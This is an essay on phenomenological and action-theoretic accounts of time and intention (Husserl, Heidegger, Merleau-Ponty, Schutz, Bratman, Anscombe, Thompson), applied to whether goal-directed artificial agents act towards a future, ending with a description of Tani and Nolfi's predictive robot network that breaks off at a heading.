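# Phenomenological accounts of time and intention, and goal-directed artificial agents

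## Time, horizon and intention in phenomenology

Phenomenology is a branch of philosophy that describes experience as people live through it. Edmund Husserl founded it in Germany around 1900, and Martin Heidegger in Germany and Maurice Merleau-Ponty in France later developed it in different directions. All three wrote at length about time, including how someone hears a tune rather than separate notes, what it is to wait for something, and what it is to be in the middle of doing something. They were describing human beings, so applying their descriptions to artificial agents, meaning robots and computer programs that learn to pursue goals, raises the question of whether such an agent acts towards a future at all.

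Artificial agents can predict things and reach targets. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment such as a game, receives a numerical score called reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. A language model agent is such a model running in a loop with tools, memory and instructions, so that it can carry out tasks. But a tide table also contains predictions, and a thermostat also reaches its target. A woman who puts on her coat because she means to go out is doing something more than either, and it is not obvious whether a trained agent is too.

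There are two questions here, one about action and one about experience. The first is whether there is prospective action, meaning that a result the agent is committed to bringing about guides what it does now. The second is whether there is anything it is like for the agent to have a future ahead of it. The phenomenologists seldom separated the two, since the people they described both act and experience. We have to separate them for machines, because a system could conceivably act in this way and have no experience of anything.

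In Husserl's method, the phenomenologist first sets aside, without denying them, her ordinary and scientific beliefs about what the world is made of, and attends to how things appear to her. When she studies time, she at first leaves out clock time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenology and Time-Consciousness* gives the example of a fifty-minute lecture. By the clock it lasts equally long for everyone in the room, though one student finds it slow and another finds it quick. They can agree about the clock time and disagree about how slow the lecture felt only because each of them can hear it as one continuing thing, and Husserl wanted to explain this ability.

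### Hearing a melody

Husserl set out the problem in his lectures on the consciousness of internal time, which Heidegger edited for publication in 1928. When a new note of a melody sounds, the listener hears it and no longer hears the one before. Strictly speaking, then, nobody seems to hear a melody, only single notes. The natural answer is that the listener hears only the present note, remembers the earlier ones and expects those to come.

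The repair fails because a single note also takes time, and when it is half over its beginning has gone. The reasoning that divided the melody into notes therefore divides each note into points, and hearing shrinks to an instant with no duration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) notes that a mere succession of experiences is not an experience of succession, so hearing each note separately would not amount to hearing the tune.

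Husserl's teacher Franz Brentano had proposed that the earlier note stays in the mind with the added feature of being past. Husserl replies that if the note is still in the mind, it is present, and adding "past" to it only gives a present note with a present label. This does not explain how anyone becomes aware of something that is no longer there. A computer's log is also a set of present records with time labels, so if Husserl is right, even a complete log would not by itself amount to an awareness of the past.

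Husserl's own answer was to drop the idea that hearing happens at an instant. Any stretch of experience has three distinct but inseparable aspects. *Primal impression* is the awareness of what is happening now, such as the note as it sounds. *Retention* is the still-present awareness of what has just passed. *Protention* is the automatic openness to what is about to come. Zahavi (2010), in *Inner (Time-)Consciousness*, stresses that the primal impression is an abstraction and that nobody ever has one on its own.

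Husserl distinguishes retaining a note from hearing its echo. The reverberation of a violin note is a faint sound that the listener hears now, whereas her retention of the loud note is not a sound at all. If she still heard the earlier notes, a melody would sound like a chord. Zahavi makes the same point about sight. Someone who watches a pedestrian cross the street sees him as having come from somewhere, but does not see a trail of fading images along his path.

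Retention is also not memory in the everyday sense. Suppose a listener runs through a melody in her head the day after a concert. Husserl observes that this recollection has the same structure as the original hearing: one note is "now" in the imagined performance, some notes have just gone, and others are about to come. Recollection thus already contains retention, so retention cannot consist of recollection. She can also begin the recollection when she likes, slow it down, or skip a passage, but she has no such control over retention. Recollection brings back a finished melody, while retention is part of how she hears a melody as a whole while it sounds. For these reasons, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the difference as one of structure, not simply of how far back each reaches.

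For Husserl, the listener keeps the notes in order because her retentions are nested. He compares present awareness to the head of a comet and the retentions to its tail. Suppose the notes are A, B and C. When B sounds, the listener hears B and retains A. When C sounds, she hears C, retains B, and retains her earlier retention of A. If R stands for retention, her awareness at that moment includes C, R(B) and R(R(A)). (The three steps are a simplification, since Husserl takes the process to be continuous.) The nesting places A before B, which Brentano's label could not do. As the music goes on, A is nested in more retentions and grows fainter until the listener can no longer make it out.

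The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts theories of temporal experience into three families. On cinematic models, experience is a series of motionless snapshots, and most defenders of these models deny that anyone directly perceives change. On retentional models, each episode of experience is momentary but represents a stretch of time. On extensional models, experience itself lasts for a short interval, so hearing three notes takes about as long as the notes last. The encyclopedia places Husserl among the retentional theorists. On Zahavi's reading, he fits there awkwardly because he came to deny that the consciousness of the now itself occurs now. The psychologist L. W. Stern, whom Husserl discusses in his lectures, objected that copies of earlier notes held in a single moment do not seem to amount to *perceiving* one note follow another, and this objection still has force.

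### Protention and expectation

Husserl wrote far more about retention than about protention, although anyone interested in action would want more on protention. In the lectures he describes it as an empty grasp of what is coming, which the next moment fills. "Empty" means that it need not contain a picture or a guess. A listener who knows the tune may protend the next phrase in some detail, but even a listener who has never heard it is ready for more. If the pianist stops in the middle of a bar, the second listener notices at once, although she had not been thinking about the next note.

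Protention differs from prediction in the ordinary sense. A forecaster who predicts rain for Tuesday makes a separate judgement about an event she has picked out in advance, and she might never have made it. Husserl calls this sort of thing expectation. Protention is directed at the coming phases of what one is already perceiving, while in expectation one pictures a future event, much as in recollection one pictures a past one. Mudri (2021), in *The constitutive function of intentionality in Husserl's phenomenology*, describes expecting something as a further mental act, which a listener does not perform between one note and the next.

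Computer scientists use "prediction" more loosely, for any computed estimate of the next input. This is closer to protention in that nothing deliberate goes on, but further from it in that the estimate is a separate result, which a program could compute and then discard. Protention is a dependent part of hearing the note that is sounding and cannot occur on its own.

Protention also leaves room for things to turn out otherwise. When the listener recalls yesterday's melody, she knows how it went on, so what her recollection looks forward to is already settled. In the concert hall, the next note might have been different, or there might have been none. Husserl finds another asymmetry in how people confirm memories and expectations. They confirm a doubtful memory by fitting it together with other memories, up to the present, but they confirm an expectation by perceiving the thing when it comes,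 at which point they no longer expect it.

Husserl briefly discusses planning at this point in the lectures. Someone with an exact plan, he says, may picture the outcome so vividly that she accepts it whole as a future reality. Even then, some details in the picture only stand in for whatever will turn out to be the case, and she is aware of them as open. This describes imagining a future well, but Husserl does not go on to ask how the planner moves from picturing the outcome to acting on it. Critics have read this gap as leaving out agency, and Alfred Schutz addressed it with his notion of a "project", an act imagined in advance as already completed.

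### How the flow is aware of itself

The listener is aware of the melody and also, without thinking about it, of hearing it. If a friend asks what she has been doing for the last minute, she can answer without having to work it out.

Husserl explains this with the same nesting of retentions. When C sounds, the listener retains B and also her earlier retention of A, which was a phase of her hearing. Her retention is therefore directed both across to the notes and back along the stream of her experience. Husserl calls the first direction transverse intentionality, through which she hears a lasting melody, and the second longitudinal intentionality, through which her hearing is continuous for her. Each depends on the other, like two sides of one thing. Husserl holds that the flow of consciousness produces its own unity, though he admits that this sounds offensive, even absurd at first.

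Husserl holds that the flow of consciousness appears to itself and needs no second flow behind it. He accepts this odd idea because it avoids an infinite regress. If an inner observer watched the flow and held it together, the observer's watching would take time too, so it would need a further observer, and so on.

Scholars disagree about what Husserl meant by inner time-consciousness. John Brough and Robert Sokolowski read him as saying that it makes people aware of their experiences as inner temporal objects. Zahavi thinks this view is wrong, both as a description and as a theory. He argues that a person absorbed in her work is not observing her own mental states, and that she can reflect on a perception only because she was already living through it. He concedes that Husserl defended the view in manuscripts from 1917–18, but argues that Husserl mostly rejected it elsewhere.

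Longitudinal intentionality bears on the question about machine experience. A program can store its earlier states and consult them later, but this closely resembles the inner observer, since one process reads what another has produced. If Zahavi is right, self-awareness is not a report that one part of a mind makes about another, and it would be hard to tell from a machine's behaviour or logs whether it was self-aware.

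### Horizon

When a person looks at a table, its back and underside are out of view, but they are still part of what she takes herself to be seeing, and she has not inferred them. Husserl calls the further possibilities implied in a present experience its *horizon*. In the lectures, he compares the unseen rear of an object with the temporal surroundings of an event, and says that in both cases the part that appears would be nothing without the part that does not. Protention belongs to this wider pattern, as does the dim sense of a longer past and future that surrounds whatever a person is attending to.

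In Mudri's account, a person looking at a table is aware of the side she cannot see partly because of her body. She can walk round the table or lean over it, and her sense that she can do so makes the hidden side a real possibility for her and not just a logical one. Other people also contribute to this awareness, since a friend across the room sees the hidden side, and she takes for granted that his is another view of the same table. Husserl also separates an inner horizon, the further detail she could find in the table itself, from an outer horizon, the other objects and concerns to which the table leads. In reinforcement learning, a "horizon" is the number of future steps that count, which has little in common with the phenomenological concept except the name.

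In Husserl's account, the hidden side of an object is something the perceiver could get to by walking round it, not an extra fact stored alongside the visible ones. A program that fills in the back of a table from a photograph produces a correct picture of the back. Whether the program has a horizon in Husserl's sense would depend on whether that picture is connected to anything the program could do.

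### Intentionality and intention

*Intentionality* is the directedness of a mental state at something. Perceiving, remembering, fearing and judging all have it. Husserl did not think that everything mental does. A headache, in Mudri's example, is not about the head. The term is easy to misread in English, because an *intention* is normally a purpose, and intentionality need not involve one.

When a pianist plays a melody, she and a listener are both conscious of the same phrase, so both have intentionality towards it, but only the pianist intends to play it. This difference matters when the pianist plays a wrong note. The listener predicted a different note and is surprised, but she has done nothing wrong and only has to revise her prediction of what comes next. The pianist has made a mistake because she didn't play what she intended, so she has to change her playing.

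Showing that a machine has intentionality would therefore not show that it intends anything. Some philosophers, for example, would grant intentionality of a sort to a system merely because its internal states stand for things in its surroundings.

### Heidegger and the priority of the future

Heidegger thought that Husserl had begun in the wrong place. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Husserl emphasized retention because he was interested in cognition, which builds up over time, whereas Heidegger emphasized the future because he was interested in practical activity. Heidegger took the Latin *intentio* literally, as "stretching out", and described the human being, which he called *Dasein* ("being-there"), as stretching out towards its own projects.

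The central claim of *Being and Time* (1927) is that people understand themselves from the possibilities they are pressing into. A teacher picks up the chalk in order to write, writes in order to explain, and explains for the sake of being a teacher. A finished lesson is a target she can reach and cross off, but she never completes being a teacher, because she is a teacher by going on teaching. Heidegger calls this pressing forward "projecting" and says outright that it has nothing to do with following a thought-out plan. People are already pressing into some possibility when they make plans.

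Heidegger uses *thrownness* for the way people find themselves already in a particular time and culture, with dispositions they did not choose, and must go on from there. A teacher giving a lesson is ahead of herself in the possibilities she is pursuing, already in a world she did not choose, and busy with chalk and students. Heidegger calls this whole structure *care*. The term means that her own existence is an issue for her, and that things therefore matter to her in one way or another, as when missing chalk is a nuisance or the bell comes too soon. It does not refer to worry or kindness.

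Heidegger bases his account of time on everyday activity. For an academic sitting in an office, three in the afternoon is the time to head to class. For a postal worker, it may be the time to return to the station. Neither experiences it as a neutral clock reading. If the class goes badly, the academic may start watching the clock, and the minutes feel longer. Heidegger thinks the series of identical moments that clocks count is what remains when people lose sight of the point of an activity. He claims that both kinds of time rest on a more basic temporality that is not a sequence. In this temporality, the future is the way a person already lives in terms of what she is to be, rather than a moment yet to arrive. Death is the limiting case, a possibility that nobody can get past. In Mudri's summary, it returns people to the situation they are already in.

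In lectures of 1925, Heidegger also complained that Husserl had treated consciousness as if it were one more object to inspect. Zahavi answers that Husserl's writings on time describe a kind of awareness that is not awareness of an object. This seems right as a defence of Husserl's account of self-awareness, but it does not answer the practical complaint, because a listener who is fully aware of her own hearing may still have nothing to do.

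### Merleau-Ponty and the body's directedness

Heidegger says little about the body, but Merleau-Ponty put it at the centre of his account. In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), he describes his body as "an attitude directed towards a certain existing or possible task", and he calls this directedness *motor intentionality*. Kelly (2002), in *Merleau-Ponty on the Body*, applies the term to activities that essentially involve a bodily understanding of space, and gives grasping as the standard case.

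When someone reaches for a mug, her hand opens to roughly the right width and turns towards the handle before it gets there. She usually has not judged where the handle is, and she may be talking about something else. Yet the shape of her hand, unlike a knee-jerk reflex, can be right or wrong for its object. Her reach is directed at something that has not happened yet, although she does not picture the result.

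Pointing at the mug differs from grasping it because pointing singles out a location. Merleau-Ponty drew on the case of Johann Schneider, a brain-injured patient who could take hold of his nose but could not point to it unless the examiner let him grasp it. Schneider could make the movements that his actual circumstances called for, but he had great trouble with movements that required him to set up an imagined situation. Merleau-Ponty concluded that a healthy body can both respond to the situation it is in and project one that is not there. Kelly reports that as late as 1992 psychologists were still reluctant to distinguish the spatial information that guides grasping from the kind that pointing requires.

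The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Maurice Merleau-Ponty (1908—1961)* describes embodiment, on his view, as a practical capacity to act, so a robot does not have a body in this sense merely because it has wheels and a shell. In *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1996) argued that the neural-network theory of the time supported Merleau-Ponty's account of skill but had a long way to go before it could reproduce the "intentional arc", the tie between skilful action and perception.

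### Where they disagree about the future

For Husserl, the future is primarily what one is about to perceive, and when it arrives it either fills or disappoints the protention that was open to it. Heidegger's future does not arrive. Being a teacher, for example, is not an event in the teacher's future, and no perception could confirm it. Merleau-Ponty, like Heidegger, starts from involvement with the world, but he finds the future in the body's readiness for a task, which can prove right or wrong within half a second. He was also less critical of Husserl than Heidegger was. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with seeing that Husserl had already given an account of lived time, though one that still separated time too far from the subject.

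Husserl and Heidegger would both reject an attempt to reconcile the philosophers by giving each a timescale, with protention for the next note, motor intentionality for the next grasp, and projects for the next ten years. Each takes his own level to be what the others rest on. Husserl holds that willing, like remembering and imagining, presupposes the consciousness of inner time. Heidegger holds that people notice a bare succession of moments once their projects have lapsed.

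The order affects how one might build an agent. Husserl's claim is about experience and translates only loosely into engineering, but it gives a builder some reason to start with a system that anticipates its next moment and work up to plans and commitments. On Heidegger's account, anticipating one moment after another never amounts to having something to do, so the builder would need to start with an agent to which something already matters.

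## A human action: baking a loaf of bread

On Thursday evening a woman decides to bake a loaf of bread for Saturday, when friends are coming to lunch. On Friday she buys yeast on her way home from work. On Saturday morning she takes a bag of flour down from the shelf, mixes and kneads the dough, reads the newspaper while it rises, and puts it in the oven. By noon there is a loaf on the table.

Unlike Husserl's listener, who could simply wait for the next note, the baker has to make the loaf herself, and she has to keep to her purpose through two nights' sleep and a day at work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three ways in which people speak of intention, and all three apply to her. On Thursday she intends to bake later. On Saturday she kneads the dough intentionally, and with the further intention of having bread for lunch. Philosophers disagree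 about which of the three explains the others. Of the four discussed here, Alfred Schutz and Michael Bratman start from the intention she has on Thursday, while Elizabeth Anscombe and Michael Thompson start from what she does on Saturday.

### The act imagined as completed

Schutz turned Husserl's account of time into an account of action. When the baker decides on Thursday to bake a loaf, she imagines the baking as something she will have done. Schutz (1945), in *On Multiple Realities*, calls an act imagined this way a project, and notes that its tense is the future perfect: by Saturday lunchtime I shall have baked a loaf.

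For Schutz, a project becomes a purpose only when the person means to carry it out. The baker may also daydream about opening a bakery and picture the shop as vividly as the loaf, but she means only to bake the loaf.

Schutz separates acting in progress from the finished act. While the baker kneads, she is occupied with the dough, which may or may not turn out as she expects. Only the finished act can be a success or a failure. If she makes a mistake in mental arithmetic, she can start again and leave no trace, but if she adds too much salt, the dough stays salty. Schutz thinks this difference is why people are responsible for their deeds and not for their thoughts.

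He also distinguishes two kinds of motive, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Schutz* explains by their tenses. The baker's *in-order-to motive* is the project itself, which is to have bread for lunch. Her *because motives* are the earlier circumstances that led her to adopt the project, such as, perhaps, her father baking on Saturdays. She finds these only by looking back at her decision and asking what came before it. Neither kind is the outcome. If the loaf burns and the smoke brings a neighbour who stays to lunch, she still did not bake in order to see him.

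The distinction will matter for trained machines, because a program's training can explain its behavior without showing that it does anything in order to achieve a result. A because-motive also differs from the backward-looking motives that the British philosopher Anscombe (1963) illustrates with revenge in *Intention*. A man who kills his brother's murderer has his brother's death in mind as he acts, whereas the baker may not notice her father's influence until years later.

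### Between Thursday and Saturday

For most of the next two days the baker neither works on the bread nor thinks about it, but she still intends to bake it. Bratman, an American philosopher, thinks a theory of intention should begin with intentions like this. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) calls people "planning creatures", meaning that they settle some things in advance and arrange others around them.

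She could have left the decision until Saturday. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons for deciding earlier. Thinking takes time, and she may not have much on the day. She also has to coordinate her activities with one another and with other people's. Her friends, for example, may want to know whether to bring bread.

On Thursday her plan is partial, since she has not chosen a recipe or decided when to get up. Bratman holds that a rational planner fills in the missing steps by the time she needs them, and keeps her plans consistent with one another and with what she believes. Both requirements shape what she thinks about next. Because she intends to bake and has no yeast, she must work out where to get some. When a colleague suggests a trip to the coast on Saturday, she can decline without comparing the merits of the trip and baking. She may well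 want to do both without being irrational, but it would be irrational to intend both while knowing that she cannot do both.

Intentions also resist reconsideration. Suppose she passes a bakery on Friday and sees a good loaf at a low price. If she reconsidered, she might decide to buy it. Bratman argues that she can still reasonably walk on, because rethinking takes effort and can upset other arrangements, and because plans she constantly reopened would be of little use to her. He disagrees here with Donald Davidson, who compared an intention for the future to an interim report on what seems best so far. But if her oven breaks and she has no other, she has to reconsider, because she cannot rationally go on intending to bake.

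Bratman applies this defence of steadfastness to people only when habit keeps them from reconsidering their plans. If the baker does reconsider, and sees that buying the loaf would be better, the general usefulness of sticking to plans gives her no reason to bake. Bratman conjectures that this limit may be unnecessary for the design of an artificial planner.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack had already sketched such a planner in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). One component proposes means to the ends the agent has adopted, and another proposes new options when circumstances change. A filter then removes options that conflict with existing plans, so the agent does not have to compare them. An override can let through an option that the filter would otherwise remove. For the baker, news that her sister is in hospital should make her reconsider her plans for Saturday, but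 an advertisement for a film should not. If the override is too sensitive, the agent's plans save it little work, but if the override is not sensitive enough, the agent misses changes that should have stopped it.

Bratman explains commitment by its role in reasoning and action, so in principle a machine could have it whether or not the machine had experiences. Storing an instruction is not enough, however. A calendar can keep the entry "bake" until Saturday, but it does not use the entry to plan how to get yeast or to rule out a conflicting trip to the coast.

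### Knowing what one is doing

A visitor asks a baker why she is pushing her hands into dough. "I'm baking bread," she says. She knows this without watching her hands. Anscombe used the question "Why?" to identify intentional actions. If the visitor asks the baker why she is humming, and she answers that she hadn't noticed she was, the humming is not intentional.

In Anscombe's best-known example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, a man moves his arm up and down. He works a pump by doing so, sends water to a house by working the pump, and poisons the people inside by sending the water, hoping to bring down a regime. He makes only one movement, but each further "Why?" leads to a broader description of it. The series also has a lower limit, because the man normally cannot say how he flexes his muscles as he pumps, and so the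 flexing is not something he does intentionally.

The baker's knowledge differs from what an observer could learn by watching her. Anscombe imagines a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he puts in his basket. *Intention* (Thompson, 1998), an encyclopedia entry on Anscombe's book, explains that if their lists don't match the basket, the detective should correct his list, while the shopper should change what is in the basket. The baker is in the shopper's position, so when the dough is too wet for the loaf she has in mind, she adds flour.

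Philosophers disagree about how much the baker must know about what she is doing for it to be intentional. Frey (2023) develops a strong form of Anscombe's view, on which the agent's practical knowledge both brings about an intentional action and makes it the action it is. Davidson and Keith Donnellan were early critics of the requirement that the agent know what she is doing. One of Bratman's examples also challenges it. A skilled player of a difficult video game aims at a target, doubts that he will hit it, and hits it. He seems to have hit it intentionally, though he could hardly have claimed to know beforehand that he would. A first-time baker who doubts that her dough will rise is in much the same position, and it seems to be enough that she knows what she is trying to do.

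Bratman then has the player try for two targets at once, in linked games that the player knows will shut down if both are about to be hit. Trying for both is sensible because it improves his chance of hitting one. But he cannot rationally intend to hit both, and he has no more reason to intend to hit one than the other. Bratman concludes that a person can do something intentionally without having intended exactly that. An agent can therefore aim at a result without being committed to it as the baker is to her loaf. Prospective action, in the sense used here, requires that commitment.

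Anscombe and Schutz appear to disagree about what the baker can know of her action while she is performing it. Schutz holds that she cannot grasp her kneading while she is absorbed in it. She has to stop and look back, and then she finds only the part she has already done. Anscombe holds that she knows what she is doing as she does it. Anscombe seems closer to the truth about the baker's answer to her visitor, because "I'm baking bread" covers the hour in the oven that is still to come, and she could not learn about that by looking back. Schutz could reply that this part of the answer comes from the project the baker formed on Thursday.

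### Reaching for the flour

If the visitor had arrived earlier and asked why she was reaching for the flour, the baker might have said "Because I'm baking bread" or "Because I want to bake bread". Thompson, in *Life and Action* (2008), calls the first a naive explanation, since it explains one action by another, and the second a sophisticated one, since it seems to mention a state of mind. He argues that the naive kind is more basic, whereas most philosophers have taken states of mind to be basic and treated the naive kind as shorthand.

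Thompson begins with grammar. "I baked a loaf" implies that there was a loaf at some point, but "I was baking a loaf" does not, since the baker may have been interrupted. A person can therefore be in the middle of an act that she never completes. Thompson treats wanting, intending, trying and doing as different degrees of progress toward completing an act, with wanting the least advanced and doing the most. Andersen illustrates the idea with bread in *The Representation of Time in Agency*. Reaching for the flour is a stage of baking, and the baking explains the reach even though it is unfinished.

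Thompson also has to explain why people say "I intend to" at all. He imagines a society whose members give only naive explanations. While her dough is rising, a baker there would have to say both that she is shaping a loaf because she is baking and that she is not shaping one. Saying "I'm going to shape it" removes the confusion. Thompson holds that such phrases indicate which phase the act has reached and do not name anything in the baker's mind.

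One objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concerns whether someone who buys flour and eggs one week and turns on the oven the next was already baking in the shop, or only preparing to. The encyclopedia's harder case is a man who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn. He can no longer do what he intends, so it is odd to say he is on the way to doing it, yet his intention still explains where he is walking.

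Speaks (2009), in *Naive and sophisticated action theories*, sets out a related objection. A man says he is fetching a knife because he is making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, but there is no jelly in the house. If he is not really making the sandwich, only his wanting or intending to make it can explain why he fetches the knife. Someone who succeeds in making the sandwich feels just the same, so the same kind of explanation must apply to him. Thompson replies that this reasoning proves too much. If there had been no clean knife, the man would only have been trying to get one, so by the same argument nobody would ever have a reason to do anything, only to try. Speaks points out that this reply may show that the objection goes wrong somewhere without showing where. *Disjunctivism about Intending* rejects both Thompson's view and Bratman's. It holds that someone acting with an intention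 is either doing the thing intentionally or failing at it in a particular way, and that the two cases share no common state of intending.

Much of Thompson's account does not depend on how this dispute is settled. Bratman, who thinks intentions are states of mind, also holds that the baker buys yeast because she is going to bake. On either view, her reach for the flour is part of something larger. A film of her arm might look the same if she were tidying the shelf. But if her friends cancel and she decides not to bake, she no longer has a reason to take down the flour, whereas someone tidying would carry on.

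### Extending Husserl's account to action

Andersen thinks that Husserl's analysis of time cannot simply be extended to cover agency, so she turns to Thompson. She points out that Husserl's method of setting aside, or *bracketing*, beliefs about the world excludes from the inquiry both the world's causal effects on a person and the person's effects on the world. Husserl could describe the baker's experience of kneading, but his description would be the same whether or not any dough changed shape. He writes constantly about "acts", but he means things like perceiving and judging, which Andersen compares to the acts of a play.

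Andersen argues that adding a description of what it feels like to act would not repair the account, because the feeling and the action do not always occur together. Psychologists call a person's feeling that she is the author of an event her *sense of agency*. According to Andersen, the brain uses a copy of each command to the muscles to predict what the movement will look and feel like, and the sense of agency arises when the prediction matches what the senses report. A mismatch can therefore weaken the feeling in someone who did cause the result. People can also fail to notice a mismatch. In experiments that Andersen cites, people saw misleading images of their own arm movements, and the images could differ surprisingly far from the real movements before anyone noticed. People can even feel that they achieved a goal when their own movements did not achieve it, provided that it came about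 at nearly the same time.

Studies of timing add to this evidence. In a 2006 study by Patrick Haggard and Jonathan Cole, which Andersen cites, people estimated the time between two events. They were fairly accurate about events they had not caused, but when the events were their own movement and its effect, they judged the interval to be shorter than it was. Psychologists call this *intentional binding*, and in 2010 Jeffrey Ebert and Daniel Wegner proposed it as an indirect measure of the sense of agency.

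Intentional binding is good evidence that acting changes how people perceive time, but it is weaker evidence about intention than the name suggests. A person who produces an effect by moving has usually both intended and caused it, so a comparison with events she did not bring about does not show whether intention or causation shortens the perceived interval. The baker also reaches for the flour hours before the loaf is done, so closeness in time can do little to connect the two. Binding might help explain why the reach feels like her own doing, but it would not show that she is reaching for the flour in order to bake.

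Andersen bases her criticism on Husserl's lectures on time, but his later writings give the future a more active role. He came to describe perceiving as a kind of striving, in which a person is drawn to see more of a thing and is satisfied or thwarted by what she finds. Soueltzis (2021), in *Protention in Husserl's Phenomenology*, likewise connects protention with affectivity, the ways things move or trouble a person, and thinks the connection is clearest when protentions are disappointed. If the baker lifts the bag of flour and finds it almost weightless, she is annoyed as well as surprised.

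This partly answers Andersen, since a person who strives towards the future is not just awaiting it. But the baker's striving to see the flour better ends when she sees it, and the flour already existed, whereas baking is meant to produce something that does not exist yet.

Schutz takes Husserl's ideas much further. Moor and Zubiaurre (2025), in *A recordação prospectiva e a possibilidade fenomenológica de uma "memória do futuro"*, connect his notion of a project with Husserl's remarks on anticipation. They argue that people can recall how they once anticipated the future, and that this ability is fundamental to practical reasoning. On Saturday the baker can remember the lunch as she pictured it on Thursday. Schutz, however, was describing people in everyday life, whose bodily movements change things and meet resistance. This partly supports Andersen, because Schutz had to bring the world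 back into Husserl's account in order to extend it.

The philosopher Shaun Gallagher extends Husserl's account to bodily movement. He argues that retention, primal impression and protention describe the control of movement as well as consciousness, even when the person is unaware of that control. As the baker's hand nears the bag, its position continues its earlier movement, and her fingers are already opening. Rick Grush's emulation theory describes a similar process in terms of information. The nervous system learns how the body and its surroundings respond to commands, and uses this to predict the results of new commands. Andersen gives the example of a dropped pen. It falls more slowly on the moon, so someone relying on predictions learned on earth would reach for it in the wrong place.

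Gallagher's extension fits the reach well, but it would fit equally well if the baker were tidying the shelf. It also changes the concept of protention, which Husserl treated as an aspect of experience. A process that controls the hand unnoticed need not be part of anyone's experience. This is a drawback if the aim is to interpret Husserl, but it helps in studying machines because researchers can look for this time structure in a robot without first deciding whether the robot is conscious.

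Andersen's own proposal also relies on bracketing. In recommending Thompson's account, she accepts that people can be wrong about what they are doing, but she proposes to set that question aside and study how they represent their actions in time. If bracketing counts against Husserl, it should count against her too. A narrower objection to Husserl still holds, because his three aspects put what a person experiences in order, but an agent also has to distinguish what she has done from what she still has to do. While the dough rises, the baker may next hear a neighbour's radio, but her next task is to heat the oven.

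### Five questions for any system

Each of the following questions concerns a feature of the baker's action that an artificial agent might have or lack. An agent may have only some of these features.

1. *Does it anticipate?* The baker's fingers open before they touch the bag. A system anticipates in this sense if something in its present state depends on what is about to happen and affects what it does. A forecast that a program computes and never uses is at best a marginal case.

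2. *Does it treat a result as something to bring about?* If the dough stays flat, the baker does not just revise her forecast but moves the bowl somewhere warmer. A thermostat would pass this test too, without doing much that resembles baking.

3. *Does each step depend on the larger act?* One way to find out is to change the end and see whether the steps change with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a cook who obsessively goes on chopping nuts after the salad is finished. Her chopping looks as it did before, but it has stopped being a step towards anything.

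4. *Does the commitment hold until it is due?* The baker's intention lasts from Thursday to Saturday, through long stretches in which she is not thinking about it. In the meantime it leads her to buy yeast and turn down an invitation, and she would give it up if the oven broke. A stored record can last as long and do none of this.

5. *Does the outcome matter to the system itself?* Schutz separates what a person expects from why she is interested in it at all. He traces all such interest to the knowledge that one will die and the fear of dying, which seems a great deal to rest a loaf on. A more modest version is enough here, namely that things can go well or badly for the baker, and that lunch without bread is a small way for them to go badly. A bread machine can also produce a loaf, but if the loaf fails, the loss is its owner's. This question comes closest to the question about experience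 without being the same, because a system might have something to lose, such as the power it needs to keep running, and feel nothing about losing it.

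## A robot that learns to predict its path through two rooms

Tani and Nolfi's *Learning to perceive the world as articulated* (1999) describes a simulated robot that travels around two rooms while a neural network learns to predict its next sensor readings. Tani used the simulation to interpret Husserl in *The Dynamical Systems Accounts for Phenomenology of Immanent Time* (2004). The simulation is a good first case because the network only predicts.

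The robot moves at a constant speed, and twenty laser sensors on its front measure the distance to whatever lies ahead. It circles one room three times, then a door opens and it goes through and circles the other room three times. The sensors record this as one unbroken stream of numbers. A person who walked the same route would remember it in pieces, such as a corridor, a left turn and a second room. Tani and Nolfi wanted the network to find such pieces for itself, while designers of earlier robots had often defined the landmarks in advance.

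Tani and Nolfi's program cuts the stream when a different part of the network becomes the best predictor of it. Cutting wherever the readings change sharply would be simpler, but the readings keep changing throughout a turn, so that method could cut one corner into several pieces.

### Modules that compete to predict

These parts are small recurrent neural networks, or modules. A recurrent network feeds some of its results from one step back in as inputs at the next, and each module has two "context units" that form this loop. Suppose two stretches of wall produce almost the same readings, but a left turn follows one and a right turn follows the other. The module can't predict the next turn from the current readings alone, but it can if the values of its context units still depend on the previous turn. Through training, the module learns to hold information in these units that helps it predict,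 and this information generally fades with time.

Five modules work side by side at the lower level. At every step, each takes in the current sensor readings and motor command and predicts the next ones. (To save computing time, Tani and Nolfi used only six of the twenty range readings.) A gate then gives each module a share in the combined prediction. Every module has a score, s, and the *softmax* function turns the five scores into shares, g, that add up to one:

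gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If one module scores 2 and the other four score 0, the first has a share of about 65 per cent and each of the others has about 9 per cent.

When the next readings arrive, the program compares them with each module's prediction. It then works out how probable it is, in hindsight, that each module was the right one for that step:

hᵢ = gᵢ exp(−eᵢ²/2σ²) / Σⱼ gⱼ exp(−eⱼ²/2σ²)

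Here eᵢ is the size of module i's error, and σ sets how heavily errors count. A module's score rises if h is larger than g and falls if h is smaller. For example, if two modules have equal shares and their exponential terms are 0.9 and 0.3, their hindsight probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, so the first gate opens further and the second closes.

The same probabilities control learning. The program corrects each module by its own error multiplied by h, so a module that is already slightly better at left turns gets most of the training on left turns and improves further. Tani and Nolfi adapted a method in which a separate network chose which specialist to use, but their program makes the choice from the prediction errors. A damping term keeps the gates from flipping at every step, so it takes some time for one module to become dominant. The program works out which module dominates over a stored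 window of recent steps, 80 in this experiment.

The higher level has five more modules of the same kind. Instead of sensor readings, they receive the five gate shares from the lower level every ten steps and predict the next set. They therefore learn the order in which the lower modules take over from one another.

### What the network learned

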